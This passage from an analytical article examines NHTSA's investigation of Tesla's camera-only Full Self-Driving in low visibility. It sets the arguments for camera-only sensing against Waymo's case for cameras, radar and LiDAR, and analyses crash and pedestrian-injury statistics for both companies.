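It also asks whether 15 public statements about FSD are accurate. Tesla wrote on X that the system "can drive in whiteout conditions", and Musk wrote there that it "can operate in all conditions". Such statements could undermine an alert by leading drivers to expect the car to cope. In 2024, NHTSA was already concerned that drivers might not realise they were responsible for deciding whether conditions suited FSD.

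One request concerns "Radar Saves Us", an internal document that Tesla submitted during the preliminary evaluation. NHTSA considers it particularly relevant to changes in degradation detection and to Tesla's understanding of the limits of cameras alone. The agency asks for related messages, test records and technical reports, and for an explanation of how the document relates to any design changes. The document's contents are not public, and its title alone supports no conclusion about radar or about what Tesla knew. Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* acknowledges that the contents are not public but infers from the title that Tesla had found radar to be safer.

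Tesla's answers were due on 12 August. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of the requests, including those about "Radar Saves Us" and photon counting. Answers about detection distances and warning times were still due in August. No answers from Tesla have appeared publicly. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026), written after a crash on 13 October, describes the investigation as continuing.

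### Photon counting and Tesla's other replies

NHTSA reports that in April 2025 Tesla described "direct photon-counting" as a breakthrough that eliminates the degradation caused by glare. The idea is to give the neural network the sensor's raw light measurements, before the usual processing turns them into a picture.

Using raw sensor data could help because ordinary processing may flatten small differences in the bright parts of an image. Suppose a pixel can count up to 10,000 photons before it saturates, and that the road produces a count of 1,000 and a person's coat 500. If glare adds 4,000 to both, the counts are 5,000 and 4,500. Random noise is roughly the square root of the count, or about 70, so the difference of 500 is still easy to detect in the raw data.

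If the glare adds 50,000 instead, both pixels saturate at 10,000 and the difference disappears. An exposure one sixth as long prevents saturation, but the counts are then about 8,500 and 8,417, a difference of 83, which is smaller than the noise of 92. Averaging neighbouring pixels recovers some of the difference but loses detail. Raw measurements can therefore make a camera work in stronger glare, but they cannot remove all of its effects. They also cannot restore light from a person if fog or dust blocks it before it reaches the lens.

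The benefit of Tesla's version depends on the cameras, the exposure and the network. NHTSA has asked Tesla for a technical description, test results, a list of the cars that have it, and an assessment of whether the change would have improved detection in each crash. Those answers would be much better evidence than the announcement.

Tesla has also changed its cameras, though accounts of the change differ. Transport Topics reports that executives said on an April 2026 call that the company had changed the cameras on older vehicles to address the issues. MarketBeat's summary of the same call quotes Musk as saying that Tesla "did change the cameras some months ago", and adds that the filings refer to older vehicles. This could mean that only newer cars have the new cameras, in which case the change would not help most of the vehicles under investigation.

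The company's main defence is that a human supervises FSD. Its website states that the system requires active supervision and does not make the car autonomous. This places a duty on the driver, but drivers can take over in time only if they are watching and can see the danger, or if the car warns them early enough.

Version 15 of FSD, which Tesla began releasing in November 2026, still requires an attentive driver (AutoSpies, *WATCH! You Think GTA 6 Looks Cool?*, 2026). According to *Tesla yeni yazılımını tanıttı* in the Turkish newspaper Sözcü, the update adapts the car's speed better to bad weather but monitors the driver's attention less strictly in the faster driving profiles. Slowing down in bad weather reduces the danger, but the looser monitoring weakens the human backup on which Tesla's defence depends.

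### When there is no driver to warn

A driverless car has to deal with poor visibility, including a dazzled camera, by itself because there is no one at the wheel to alert. On 3 September 2026, Tesla began commercial service in Austin, Texas, with a small number of Cybercabs, which have no conventional steering wheel or brake pedal. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) opens a separate inquiry into how Tesla certified these vehicles, not how they perform in poor visibility.

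The car's first option is to slow down until it can stop within the distance at which it can recognise a person. The table shows the maximum speed for each recognition distance, calculated from the stopping-distance formula with the same delay of 0.4 seconds.

| Distance at which the car can recognise a person | Highest speed, dry road | Highest speed, slippery road |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 33 km/h | 24 km/h |
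| 20 m | 51 km/h | 35 km/h |
| 40 m | 75 km/h | 51 km/h |
| 80 m | 110 km/h | 74 km/h |

The car must use the detection distance for the least visible person it has to protect, not for lane markings or the lights of other vehicles. It should also slow down before visibility gets worse. Software can predict when the car will face a low sun by calculating the sun's position and checking the map for bends. A bank of fog or dust is harder to predict, but the car may detect it ahead or receive a warning from another vehicle.

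Slowing down is not always enough, because on a motorway a driver who also has poor visibility may run into the back of a car travelling at 24 km/h. In such conditions, the car has to leave the road or stop somewhere safer while its cameras can still see well enough to get it there. Stopping in a live lane is a last resort, as the earlier collisions at the scene in Arizona illustrate.

The car can clear dirt or water from a sensor with wipers, jets or heaters, then check whether the image has improved. Cleaning does not help against fog or a low sun, so the software should not keep repeating it while the car continues at full speed. A driverless car can also stay parked if its sensors are dirty or the forecast conditions are outside its ODD, and the operator can withdraw the whole fleet when fog is forecast. This is safer than relying on each car to detect the fog at speed, but it makes the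 service less dependable, so the operator has a commercial reason to set the limits too loosely.

### Monitors that brake independently

A car can also have a separate system that stops it for an obstacle, whether or not the main system has detected that its visibility is poor. *Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Pan, Nenchev and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system for an experimental vehicle at the University of the Bundeswehr Munich. This system has its own LiDAR, mounted low at the front of the vehicle, and a small computer that can command the brakes.

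The main system sends the monitor only its planned path. From this, the monitor calculates the corridor the car's body will sweep through, long enough to cover the reaction and braking distances at the current speed. The corridor has to follow bends because the corners of a turning car follow different lines from its centre. A straight corridor might miss an obstacle on the outside of the turn or make the car brake for a parked vehicle beside it.

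The monitor discards LiDAR points outside the corridor, groups the rest into objects and tracks them. It then considers two kinds of evidence:

- **Position.** The monitor brakes if an object stays in the emergency part of the corridor for a set number of scans. It brakes at once if the object is already close and blocks enough of the way.
- **Timing.** Once the monitor has a reliable speed for the object, it calculates whether the object will still be in the way when the car arrives, and whether braking has become urgent. This has to remain true over several scans.

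Either kind of evidence is enough if it is conclusive, and the monitor combines them if both are only partial. The monitor uses position alone at first, so it can react when someone suddenly steps out without waiting for a speed estimate. It also doesn't have to decide whether the object is a person, a step that delayed Uber's software in Tempe.

Pan and colleagues compared three corridor shapes in simulated turns with a stationary obstacle at the outer edge. Only the corridor that followed the car's swept path detected the obstacle in every trial and prevented a collision in every case tested. One simpler shape detected the obstacle too late, and the other often missed it. The researchers also checked the corridor on recorded drives around a campus, but tested the braking decisions only in simulation. The results are therefore stronger evidence for the method's geometry than for its reliability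 in traffic.

Some designs prepare for failure. In some of these, the car follows its intended path only while it has a collision-free alternative, such as a safe stop. One such design stores short paths that each end in a stop, so the car can follow one if its main system fails. That path remains safe only if the predictions used to plan it allow for people the cameras might already have missed.

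A LiDAR monitor works well in glare because it can detect an obstacle without first determining that the cameras are dazzled. In thick fog, however, the LiDAR's range shrinks, and the corridor may appear empty only because its light has not reached the person. The monitor therefore also needs to detect when the LiDAR is degraded, and the car must slow down to match the reduced range.

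## The argument for camera-only driving, premise by premise

Tesla has chosen to do without hardware such as a separate LiDAR monitor. Its cars detect people with cameras alone, both when a driver is supervising and in the Cybercab, which has no driver. Elon Musk, the chief executive, and Ashok Elluswamy, the vice president for AI, have defended this choice in many short statements. Together they make an argument with four premises:

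1. People drive with their eyes, so vision is enough.
2. Cameras already capture the information a car needs, and what remains is an AI problem.
3. Extra sensors conflict with the cameras and add noise, so removing them can make a car safer.
4. Cameras are cheap, so Tesla can build a large fleet, whose data improve the system and whose spread saves more lives.

If the first two premises are true, a car can do without radar and LiDAR. The third is a reason to leave them out even if they cost nothing. The fourth could justify leaving them out even if that made each car slightly less safe.

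Tesla began acting on this argument in 2021. That April, Musk called radar one of the last "crutches" the company wanted to discard, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Phases Out Radar Sensors, Shifts to Camera-Based Autopilot* (2021). From May, Tesla built the Model 3 and Model Y for North America without radar. Motor Authority reported that the Model S and Model X followed in February 2022. Cars for other markets kept radar for a time. Tesla also switched off the radar in cars it had already sold.

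### People drive with their eyes

Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* quotes Musk arguing on Twitter that humans drive with eyes and biological neural networks, so cameras and artificial neural networks are the "only way to achieve generalized solution to self-driving". Human drivers prove that vision can be enough to drive as well as a human, but not that it is the only way. Waymo's taxis already use three kinds of sensor to drive with nobody at the wheel, though only in cities that Waymo has mapped.

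Waymo's co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, accepts the modest version of this premise. In a 2026 talk at the start-up investor Y Combinator, transcribed in CleanTechnica's *Waymo CEO* (2026), he said that cameras alone were a very reasonable choice for roughly matching a human driver or for building a driver-assistance product.

Cameras also compare well with eyes. A person with normal eyesight can make out details about 0.017 degrees across, but only in the small area where they look directly. A camera with pixels 0.02 degrees wide comes close to that across its whole image, and a car can have cameras facing in every direction at once. Waymo says its newest cameras, which have 17 megapixels, can pick out details in deep shadow while high beams shine straight into them. It also says they cost no more than ordinary car cameras.

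A driver, however, can lower the sun visor or lean over to see past a dirty patch of windscreen. Drivers also use their ears, and Waymo fits its cars with microphones that locate sirens. Most importantly, cameras as good as eyes are not enough if the software is worse than the human brain, which can recognise a person in an unfamiliar costume without thousands of labelled examples.

A camera-only car could still be safer than a human driver without seeing any better, because it reacts faster and is never impaired by alcohol or distracted by a phone. Suppose a person becomes recognisable 30 m ahead of a car doing 50 km/h on a dry road. Software with a delay of 0.4 seconds stops the car in 20 m. A driver who takes 2 seconds to react covers 28 m before braking and hits the person at about 46 km/h.

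Dolgov objects that this advantage has a limit. For a driverless car that is far safer than a human, he said, weak sensing produces "a safety curve that flattens out way too early". Suppose human drivers hit 100 pedestrians, 90 because the drivers were slow, distracted or drunk, and 10 because no eye could have seen them in time to stop at the car's speed. Perfect software with cameras that see only as well as an eye, driving at the same speeds, would avoid the 90 but still hit the 10. It would be ten times safer than the human drivers, but no change to the software could make it safer at those speeds. Protecting the other 10 would require seeing better than an eye or driving more slowly.

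Dolgov gave no figure for where the curve flattens, and the real split between the two groups is unknown. Three quarters of US pedestrian deaths happen in the dark, which suggests that visibility matters a great deal, but drunk and tired drivers are also more common at night.

How much the objection matters depends on how safe a driverless car has to be. *Waymo Says Bar Higher Than Human Driving For Autonomy* (Jain, 2026) reports that Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, thinks it must be safer than a human driver. Musk's ambitions require this too. *特斯拉股东大会* (新浪汽车, 2026), a Chinese account of Tesla's shareholder meeting on 3 December 2026, reports him saying that assisted driving could eventually save nearly a million lives a year. The same account puts annual road deaths worldwide at about a million. A system that only matched human drivers would save none of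 those lives, so the comparison with human eyes cannot by itself support Musk's claim.

### Whether the image contains enough information

Tesla needs a stronger claim, which Elluswamy made at the ScaledML conference in January 2026. "The self-driving problem is not a sensor problem, it's an AI problem," he said, adding that the cameras already have enough information. New India Abroad's *Online fury at Tesla VP Elluswamy’s 'need AI, not sensors' claim* describes how Tesla's end-to-end system converts raw video, the car's own motion and navigation data directly into steering, acceleration and braking.

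Many known failures fit his description. In Tempe, the sensors registered the woman in time, but the software misinterpreted the data. *Teslas robottaxi under lupp*, published by Dagens PS, reports that Tesla's supervised system had trouble with speed limits and road signs in tests in Belgium and Denmark, and that one car drove onto a cycle path in Copenhagen. Adding radar would not have helped with the signs, because radar cannot read them.

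Software updates also support the argument. According to 凤凰网's *一文看懂2026特斯拉股东大会* (2026), Tesla began sending version 15 of Full Self-Driving (FSD) to North American cars on 21 November 2026 and says it handles critical safety scenarios 25 times better than the previous version. The figure means little unless Tesla says which scenarios it counted and how. But if an update to existing cars brought even a fraction of that gain, the old software was using only part of what the cameras recorded.

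Even in thick fog, a camera can record a measurable difference between a pedestrian and the background. With a visibility of 50 m, a grey coat that has a contrast of 20 percent in clear air still has a contrast of 2 percent at 38 m, the distance a car doing 50 km/h needs to stop on a slippery road. If each pixel records 10,000 photons, random noise is about 1 percent per pixel. An adult at that distance covers about 3,500 pixels, and averaging over them reduces the noise to about 0.02 percent, far below the contrast. But real fog is uneven, and a slightly thicker patch may also differ from its surroundings by 2 percent. Telling that patch from a person by its shape and movement requires better software, as Elluswamy would expect.

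Where glare saturates the image, however, the road and the person both appear at the sensor's maximum value. The likelihood ratio is then exactly 1, so no network can detect the person from that part of the image, whatever the size of the network or its training set. Earlier images may help if they show the person, but they won't show someone who first steps out into the glare. A leaf over the lens has the same effect. Thirumalai told Axios that AI can do little about something it cannot see.

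Dolgov illustrated it with recordings from Waymo's cars, described in Electrek's *Waymo CEO explains why Tesla’s camera-only self-driving falls short* (2026). In a dust storm in Phoenix, the camera image showed almost nothing, while the LiDAR clearly picked out a pedestrian at the roadside. In other recordings, people climbed over a concrete barrier onto a road at night, and children chased dogs across an unlit street. *Waymo experimenting with a generative AI frontier model* (Mathews, 2025) reports that Thirumalai showed a video in 2025 in which LiDAR had picked up people about to jump into the road when the cameras had not.

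These recordings are good evidence that such situations occur, but Waymo chose them, so they don't show how often. Video that looks black or grey to people may also contain differences that a network could use, as the fog calculation suggests. A fairer test would give the raw camera data to the best available camera-only network and measure the distance at which it detects each person.

Tesla's supporters can answer that a car should slow down when it can't see as far, as a careful human would. This works well for fog on a city street, but less well on a motorway or in sudden glare. If slowing down isn't enough, the car has to stay off the road.

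Tesla has partly taken that option. Potter's *Elon Musk Says Gray Kittens Are Grounding Tesla Robotaxis At Night* reports that on 3 October 2026 Musk announced that Tesla's driverless taxis in Austin would run until 11 p.m. instead of 10 p.m. He said the main remaining problem was to avoid running over pets, "grey kittens on grey tarmac in the dark". The sun sets soon after seven in Austin in early October, so the cars were already driving for hours after dark. A kitten is much smaller than a pedestrian, but a person in a grey coat who has fallen in the road poses a similar problem for the camera.

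LiDAR has not solved this problem either. Dagens PS notes that Musk's remark followed several cases of Waymo cars injuring or killing pets. A LiDAR may return an echo from a small animal, but the software still has to identify it as something the car should respond to.

Elluswamy's premise therefore holds for most driving, perhaps including more foggy and dark conditions than his critics allow. It fails when light from the person does not reach the sensor or glare obscures it. Better AI alone will not be enough in those conditions, but a developer can add a sensor or restrict when and how fast the car drives.

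### When a second sensor makes things worse

In August 2025 Musk wrote that LiDAR and radar "reduce safety due to sensor contention", and asked which sensor should take precedence when they disagree with the cameras. He added that Tesla had turned off its radars to increase safety. Electrek's *Elon Musk is lying about Tesla’s self-driving* (2025) quotes these posts and disputes them.

A simple calculation shows when he is right. Let a camera measure a person's sideways position with a typical error σ₁ of 0.1 m and a radar with an error σ₂ of 0.7 m. If the software takes the plain average of the two, the error of the result is

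σ = ½ · √(σ₁² + σ₂²)

or 0.35 m, three and a half times worse than the camera alone. Plain averaging makes the estimate worse whenever the second sensor's error is more than about 1.7 times the first's (the square root of 3). If the software instead uses the 1/σ² weights described earlier, the error is

σ = 1 / √(1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²)

This gives 0.099 m, slightly better than the camera alone. With correct weights and independent errors, adding a second sensor cannot make the estimate worse, and the system does not have to choose between the two. The entrepreneur Amir Husain likewise replied to Musk that fusion produces a better estimate than either sensor alone.

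Musk's premise therefore holds only when fusion is done badly. But sensors are hard to weight correctly because their reliability changes with the weather and the scene. The radars that Tesla removed in 2021 were probably hard to weight. If, like other conventional radars, they could not distinguish a bridge from a stopped car, Tesla might reasonably have decided that its cars would work better without them.

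Imaging radar weakens that reasoning, as Musk reportedly accepted. In private messages to an Electrek journalist in May 2021, he wrote that "vision with high-resolution radar would be better than pure vision", but said that no such radar existed. The journalist pointed him to existing ones and got no reply. Electrek (2023) also described Musk as frustrated mainly with the quality of the radars.

Musk appears to have changed his position since the reported concession. According to TeslaMagz, a fan site, he says Tesla developed a high-resolution radar for some Model S and Model X cars and turned it off because it could not compare with cameras. But radar is most valuable in conditions where cameras fail, such as thick fog, so comparing one sensor with the other is the wrong test. Tesla would have to show that the cameras and the new radar together did worse than the cameras alone, and in which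 conditions.

Removing radar ends its disagreements with the cameras, but the cameras' errors may remain. If a camera-only car misses a pedestrian whom radar would have detected, it gets no warning and carries on. Tesla's cars also still have to reconcile conflicting images, because any of their eight cameras can disagree with the others when it is dirty or faces the sun.

There is little public evidence on what happened after Tesla dropped radar. The 2023 Electrek article quotes a report that Musk overruled his engineers and that crashes and near misses then increased. The report was based on interviews with nearly a dozen former employees, test drivers, safety officials and other experts. Interviews cannot establish a rate, and the increase could reflect the growing number of Teslas on the road. Tesla could have tested its claim by switching off the radar in a random half of its radar-equipped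 cars and comparing how often each half braked unnecessarily or too late.

### Cheap cars and large fleets

Musk has long objected to the cost of LiDAR, and in 2019 he called it "a fool's errand", expensive and unnecessary. Asterisk's *Seeing Like a Sedan* gives the best version of the fourth premise, arguing that serving the American market alone will take millions of driverless vehicles, so the cost of each one helps determine how quickly people benefit.

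Tesla removed radar first from its best-selling models to collect a large volume of road data quickly, according to GearBrain's *Why Tesla is now shipping cars without radar sensors for Autopilot*. By December 2026, Tesla had 1.7 million paying FSD customers, MarketBeat's *Tesla Explores Possible SpaceX Combination as Cybercab Takes Center Stage* reports. Their cars encounter far more rare situations than any test fleet could.

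Tesla began taking invitation-only orders for the Cybercab at $29,990 in November, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Tesla's 2026 shareholder meeting* (2026). Electrek has heard that a complete Waymo vehicle, including its sensors, will soon cost about $60,000. The comparison is rough because the first figure is a sale price and the second is a rumoured cost.

A $30,000 price difference adds 10 cents a mile for a taxi that drives 300,000 miles. For a private buyer, it doubles the purchase price, and the car will probably cover far fewer miles. The premise is therefore stronger for privately owned cars than for robotaxis. The price difference may also shrink as LiDAR and radar get cheaper. Dolgov warned that anyone who rejects a sensor because of today's price is relying on a figure that will soon be out of date.

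The two driverless services show the effect of the price difference so far. Tesla's figures come from Tesla investor Gene Munster's summary of the December meeting, in Freedom Bunker's *‘SpaceX Merger Not Guaranteed’* (2026). Waymo's are the ones Electrek reported in August.

| | Tesla, December 2026 | Waymo, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors for detecting people | Cameras | Cameras, radar and LiDAR |
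| Driverless miles in total | Over 10 million | About 220 million |
| Recent pace, miles a week | About 0.9 million | About 2.7 million |
| Cities | 8 | 15 |

Waymo built the larger service despite its expensive sensors. Tesla's total was only 2 million miles at the end of September, but its Cybercab fleet grew from about 300 to over 1,000 in less than two months. Electrek's August description of Tesla's 380,000 driverless miles as little more than a demonstration is now out of date, and the growth since then supports the claim that a fleet of cheap cars can grow quickly.

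Whether that saves lives depends on how safe each car is. The number of deaths a fleet prevents in a year is

lives saved = N · m · (h − s)

where N is the number of cars, m is the distance each one drives in a year, h is the death rate of human drivers and s is that of the system. Take a budget of $30 billion, which buys a million cars at $30,000 or half a million at $60,000. If the dearer car causes 90 percent fewer deaths per mile than human drivers, the cheaper one saves as many lives once it causes 45 percent fewer. A camera-only car could therefore be the better choice for the public even if it were clearly less safe than its rival. If it only matched human drivers, it would save nobody, however many Tesla built. If it were worse, a larger fleet would kill more people.

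This calculation gives every life the same weight, regardless of who bears the risk. Unlike passengers, who can choose which company's taxi to take, pedestrians have no say in which one comes down the street.

More driving data helps a network interpret what its cameras record, but it cannot recover information the cameras failed to capture. The most useful examples, people the cameras missed, may also never reach the training set. Nor does a fleet have to be camera-only to be large. As LiDAR becomes more common in ordinary cars, other makers can collect data from customers' cars and compare the readings from different sensors.

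### Waymo's case for three sensors

Waymo argues in an August 2026 post that cameras are incredible, "but they aren't enough". Its goal is a car that is much safer than a human driver and has nobody to take over. Its cars will often encounter darkness, glare, dust and heavy rain because the fleet drives millions of miles a week. Waymo believes no single type of sensor can handle all of these conditions.

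Waymo's fifth-generation cars carry 29 cameras, five LiDARs and six radars. The sixth generation has fewer than half as many cameras, and its short-range LiDARs cover the same areas as the cameras so that the software can accurately measure the distance to what the cameras detect. Waymo considers this especially important close to pedestrians, cyclists and opening car doors. The reduction in cameras shows that Waymo does not believe more sensors are always better, and Dolgov acknowledged in his talk that each added sensor makes the system more complex.

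Engineers describe reliability in "nines": 99 percent is two nines, 99.9 percent is three, and each additional nine means one-tenth as many failures. Dolgov estimates that each nine takes about ten times as much effort as the one before. A camera-only system may therefore improve quickly at first but level off before it is good enough to drive alone.

Tesla's own figure, a 25-fold improvement, equals about 1.4 nines, while a driver who catches 99 of every 100 of the system's misses adds two. Even if Tesla's figure applied to missed pedestrians, one update of that size would not make up for removing the driver, though two might.

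Laura Major, who heads the robotaxi company Motional, agrees with Waymo. She told TechRadar (*Waymo CEO says camera-only self-driving systems can’t support fully autonomous driving systems*) that rivals who often rely on cameras alone reach "90% performance" very quickly, but that this is not enough for a car without a driver. Motional uses radar and LiDAR as well as cameras, so it shares Waymo's commercial interest in this conclusion.

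Waymo says its 200 million driverless miles have made the need for several sensors clear. Cars with cameras, radar and LiDAR drove all of those miles, so they are strong evidence that a car with all three can work, but much weaker evidence that it needs all three. Having all three also does not guarantee safety, since a Cruise taxi equipped with them dragged a woman along the street.

Waymo's training experiments bear more directly on the question. Waymo found far better visibility with all three sensors than with any removed, but it has not published the figures. If its engineers removed LiDAR from a network designed around it, the result would be weak evidence about a network designed for cameras from the start. Waymo could publish how many pedestrians each version missed within braking distance, by day, at night and in glare, after training each version properly for its sensors.

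Waymo would benefit if regulators and the public came to expect cameras, radar and LiDAR, since it already has all three and its largest rival does not. Axios points out that the safety standards Waymo wants the industry to adopt would favor it because of its head start. Waymo's commercial interest is a reason to ask for the figures, but it does not invalidate the physical argument for using all three sensors.

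Waymo's statements also differ on what the extra sensors are for. The company emphasises redundancy in its posts, while Dolgov said the sensors are "not backups to each other" and that Waymo's software merges their data into a single view. Yet he also described a car with a tree branch stuck on it. The wipers could not remove the branch, and the car used its other sensors to drive itself back to the depot. Both accounts can be true, but a sensor counts as a backup only if it can stop the car when the merged view is wrong.

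### Positions in between

Many engineers would choose sensors according to who is responsible for the driving. They consider cameras and radar enough while a human supervises, but think a driverless car also needs LiDAR. BYD took a similar approach in its "God's Eye" driver-assistance range, launched in February 2025, with cameras and radar in the basic system and LiDAR added in the two more expensive ones. Mercedes-Benz used all three sensors in Drive Pilot, the Level 3 system it began selling in Germany in 2022.

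Dolgov concedes that cameras are reasonable for driver assistance. The reasoning is that a driver makes up for many of the system's misses, but drivers also rely on vision. In the fatal crash on Interstate 17 in Arizona, the sun dazzled both the driver and the cameras. It would not have dazzled radar. Radar may therefore be especially valuable in a supervised car, where a human is already watching the road and another camera would add little independence. This makes Dolgov's concession more generous to Tesla than necessary.

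Others would judge the whole vehicle and leave the choice of sensors to its maker. Thirumalai came close to this view in 2025. He would not say directly whether camera-only cars were safe for public roads, saying that one has to consider "the whole process" by which a company builds, tests and validates a system. He also said it would be great if another company matched Waymo's safety at Waymo's scale with a different system.

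This principle is sound, since it makes no difference to a pedestrian which sensor detects them. It is harder to apply before a company has driven enough miles to be judged by results. Until then, an assessor has to rely on tests and engineering arguments, and a camera-only maker cannot argue that two independent sensing channels are unlikely to miss the same pedestrian. Makers can be free to choose their sensors and still be asked for different evidence depending on their choice.

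### What makers use and what regulators require

Tesla is the exception among robotaxi companies in relying on cameras alone. Contrary Research reports that Waymo and Zoox in the United States and Baidu and Pony.ai in China combine several kinds of sensor. AutoX, a Chinese company, deployed a camera-based system in 2017 but had added LiDAR by 2019, according to InsideEVs' *Tesla CEO Elon Musk Calls Lidar 'Fool's Errand,' Other Experts Agree*. Wayve, a British start-up, maintained at that time, like Tesla, that cameras were enough.

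Carmakers that sell driver assistance are more divided. All six cars that NHTSA tested for its braking standard combined a camera with radar, while Subaru's EyeSight measures distance with two cameras. In China, Xpeng left LiDAR out of its P7+ saloon in 2024 but kept radar. Leaving out LiDAR is thus much more common than relying on cameras alone. Evidence that a car can manage without LiDAR does not show that it can also manage without radar.

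The US braking standard, FMVSS 127, and its UN counterpart, Regulation 152, specify what the car must do in a test but don't require a particular sensor. Tesla's camera-only taxis operate without drivers in Texas and Florida.

Denmark, the Netherlands and Belgium had provisionally approved Tesla's supervised system by October 2026, and Finland and Italy have since followed. The EU as a whole had not approved it, but observers thought a vote was possible in December. Musk said at the shareholder meeting that he hoped for approval in Europe and China that month. The national approvals show that these authorities accept a camera-only car with a driver watching the road, but not whether they would accept one without that supervision.

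A rule that lets carmakers choose their sensors protects pedestrians only in the conditions its tests cover. A camera-only car can pass the US and UN tests without being tested in glare or fog, where radar or LiDAR might help. Without mandating a particular sensor, regulators could require each maker to show how far away its car recognises a person in low sun, in fog and on an unlit road, and to show that the car drives slowly enough to stop within that distance.

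## What crash records show

Where regulators let companies choose their own sensors, crash records should eventually show which choices were safer. Waymo has driven enough miles for a meaningful comparison with human drivers, even on pedestrian crashes. Tesla's driverless record is much shorter, and its larger supervised record depends on the people behind the wheel.

### Waymo's pedestrian record

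By the end of June 2026, Waymo's taxis had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five US metropolitan areas. Waymo counts seven crashes in which a pedestrian was hurt, which is 93 percent fewer than the 93 crashes it estimates human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places.

With only seven crashes, chance could have affected the count considerably. Waymo's summary gives no confidence interval for pedestrians, but one can be calculated from the count. If such crashes happen independently and at a steady rate, the 95 percent confidence interval for their long-run average is 2.8 to 14.4. Dividing by 93 gives a reduction of about 84 to 97 percent, although this treats the 93 as exact when it is not.

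The result has been stable. Three months earlier, Waymo reported six such crashes in 220.6 million miles, against 81 expected. The next 51 million miles therefore added one crash, while the human benchmark grew by 12. (Waymo was by then driving nearly 4 million miles a week, well above the 2.7 million that Electrek reported in August.)

Much less is known about deaths. Waymo does not report them separately because it has not driven enough miles for a statistically significant result. Instead, it reports a combined count of crashes that killed or seriously injured any road user. It had about three of these, where human drivers would have had 58. Waymo has also driven far fewer than the 1.5 billion miles that the rule of three requires for pedestrian deaths.

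Crash counts don't show how often a car fails to detect pedestrians. In January 2026, a child ran into a street in Santa Monica from behind a double-parked SUV, and a Waymo taxi hit the child. According to CBS News' *Tesla robotaxis involved in 14 crashes since launching in Austin, Texas*, Waymo said the car had detected someone and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph, which removes about seven-eighths of its kinetic energy. The child had minor injuries. A crash count counts this the same as a collision in which the car never braked, and it leaves out pedestrians the car failed to detect who stepped back in time.

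### How Waymo builds the human benchmark

Waymo bases its comparison with human drivers on police crash records and official mileage estimates for the counties where it operates. It includes only passenger vehicles on surface streets, and it counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes. In 2022, 10.5 million vehicles were in 5.9 million police-reported crashes in the United States, during 3.2 trillion miles of driving. That is one crash per 540,000 miles but one crashed vehicle per 300,000 miles. The crashed-vehicle rate is the fair comparison because a taxi company's record includes every crash that any of its vehicles has.

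The first of two corrections accounts for crashes that nobody reports to the police. NHTSA estimates that 32 percent of injury crashes go unreported, and correcting for this raises the benchmark by nearly half. The national estimate may be too high for pedestrians, since people are probably more likely to call the police when a car has hit someone on foot. The conclusion would hold without this correction. The number of expected crashes would be 63 instead of 93, and Waymo's reduction would be 89 percent, with an interval of about 77 to 96 percent.

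The second correction gives more weight to the areas where Waymo drives most. This matters because the human benchmark for injury crashes is 6.71 per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. Waymo cannot adjust for the time of day, because the mileage data are annual averages. Human crash rates are higher late at night, so the comparison overstates Waymo's safety relative to human drivers if Waymo drives a smaller share of its miles at night than other traffic does, and understates it if the share is larger.

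The benchmark also includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers. They belong in an estimate of what happens when Waymo's taxis replace ordinary traffic, but a sober, attentive driver would be harder to beat. Waymo also leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its own vehicle, such as a taxi making another car swerve into a pedestrian, because these are also missing from police data.

### What outside researchers found

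The main independent check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS). In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read companies' descriptions of their crashes and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. They judged that only 22 percent of 736 crashes would have been reported (IIHS, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, 2026). Most of the others were too minor to report.

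Over about 50 million driverless miles up to 2024, Waymo had 64 police-reportable crashes, a rate 68 percent below that of human drivers. Its rate of injury crashes was 81 percent lower, close to the 82 percent Waymo itself reports for its longer record. Results varied by city, from 76 percent fewer crashes in Phoenix to 35 percent fewer in San Francisco and 4 percent more in Austin, where the sample was small. The institute published no separate figure for pedestrians.

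Its researchers judged the crashes themselves, but they had to use mileage that Waymo supplied and descriptions that the operators wrote. Those descriptions can affect how a crash is classified. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, had a language model classify driverless crashes from the same kind of text. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact showed that the automated car had struck the other vehicle, but the model classified only seven of them that way. Jang attributes this to the model drifting towards the operator's account.

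Jang also examined critics' common objection that driverless taxis cause fewer injuries partly because they are often empty. About half of the driverless crashes had no passenger aboard. Among crashes serious enough to compare, 28 percent of the driverless ones injured somebody, against 66 percent of the human ones. When only occupied taxis were counted, the driverless figure rose to 44 percent, so empty cars account for about 42 percent of the gap. This is a real problem for claims about injuries in general, but it hardly affects the pedestrian result, because pedestrians are outside the car.

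Carol Flannagan of the University of Michigan's transportation research institute said that Waymo's cars now drive enough to be compared directly with human drivers, and that consistent results across cities strengthen the conclusions. Waymo selected her comment for its own post (Waymo, 2026). Other analysts have noted that the data are limited to urban roads the company has already mapped (Quartz, 2026). The data are good evidence that Waymo's whole system injures far fewer pedestrians than human drivers do on those roads.

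### Tesla's figures for supervised driving

Tesla's finance chief has reportedly called a car using FSD "10x safer" than a human-driven one, and Elon Musk has used a chart to claim 85 percent fewer crashes. In June 2026, US senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal asked NHTSA to examine such claims. In their letter (Senator Markey's office, 2026), which relies heavily on a Reuters investigation, they object to Tesla's method on four grounds.

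The most serious flaw in Tesla's comparison is that it set crashes of Tesla cars in which an airbag went off against national data on crashes after which a vehicle needed towing, a broader category. If airbags went off in half of the crashes that led to a tow, a fleet exactly as safe as the average would appear to crash half as often. Federal data on airbag crashes exist, so Tesla could have avoided the problem.

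Tesla also compared its cars with the whole US fleet, which is much older. Insurance data give a rough idea of how much this matters. In a study covering 25 million Waymo miles, the taxis had 92 percent fewer bodily injury claims than human-driven cars of all ages and 90 percent fewer than those from model years 2018 to 2021, so the newer cars must have had about 20 percent fewer claims than the average. The senators are right about the bias, but on this evidence age explains only a small part of a tenfold difference. The age difference and the airbag example together would make an average fleet look 2.5 times safer than it is.

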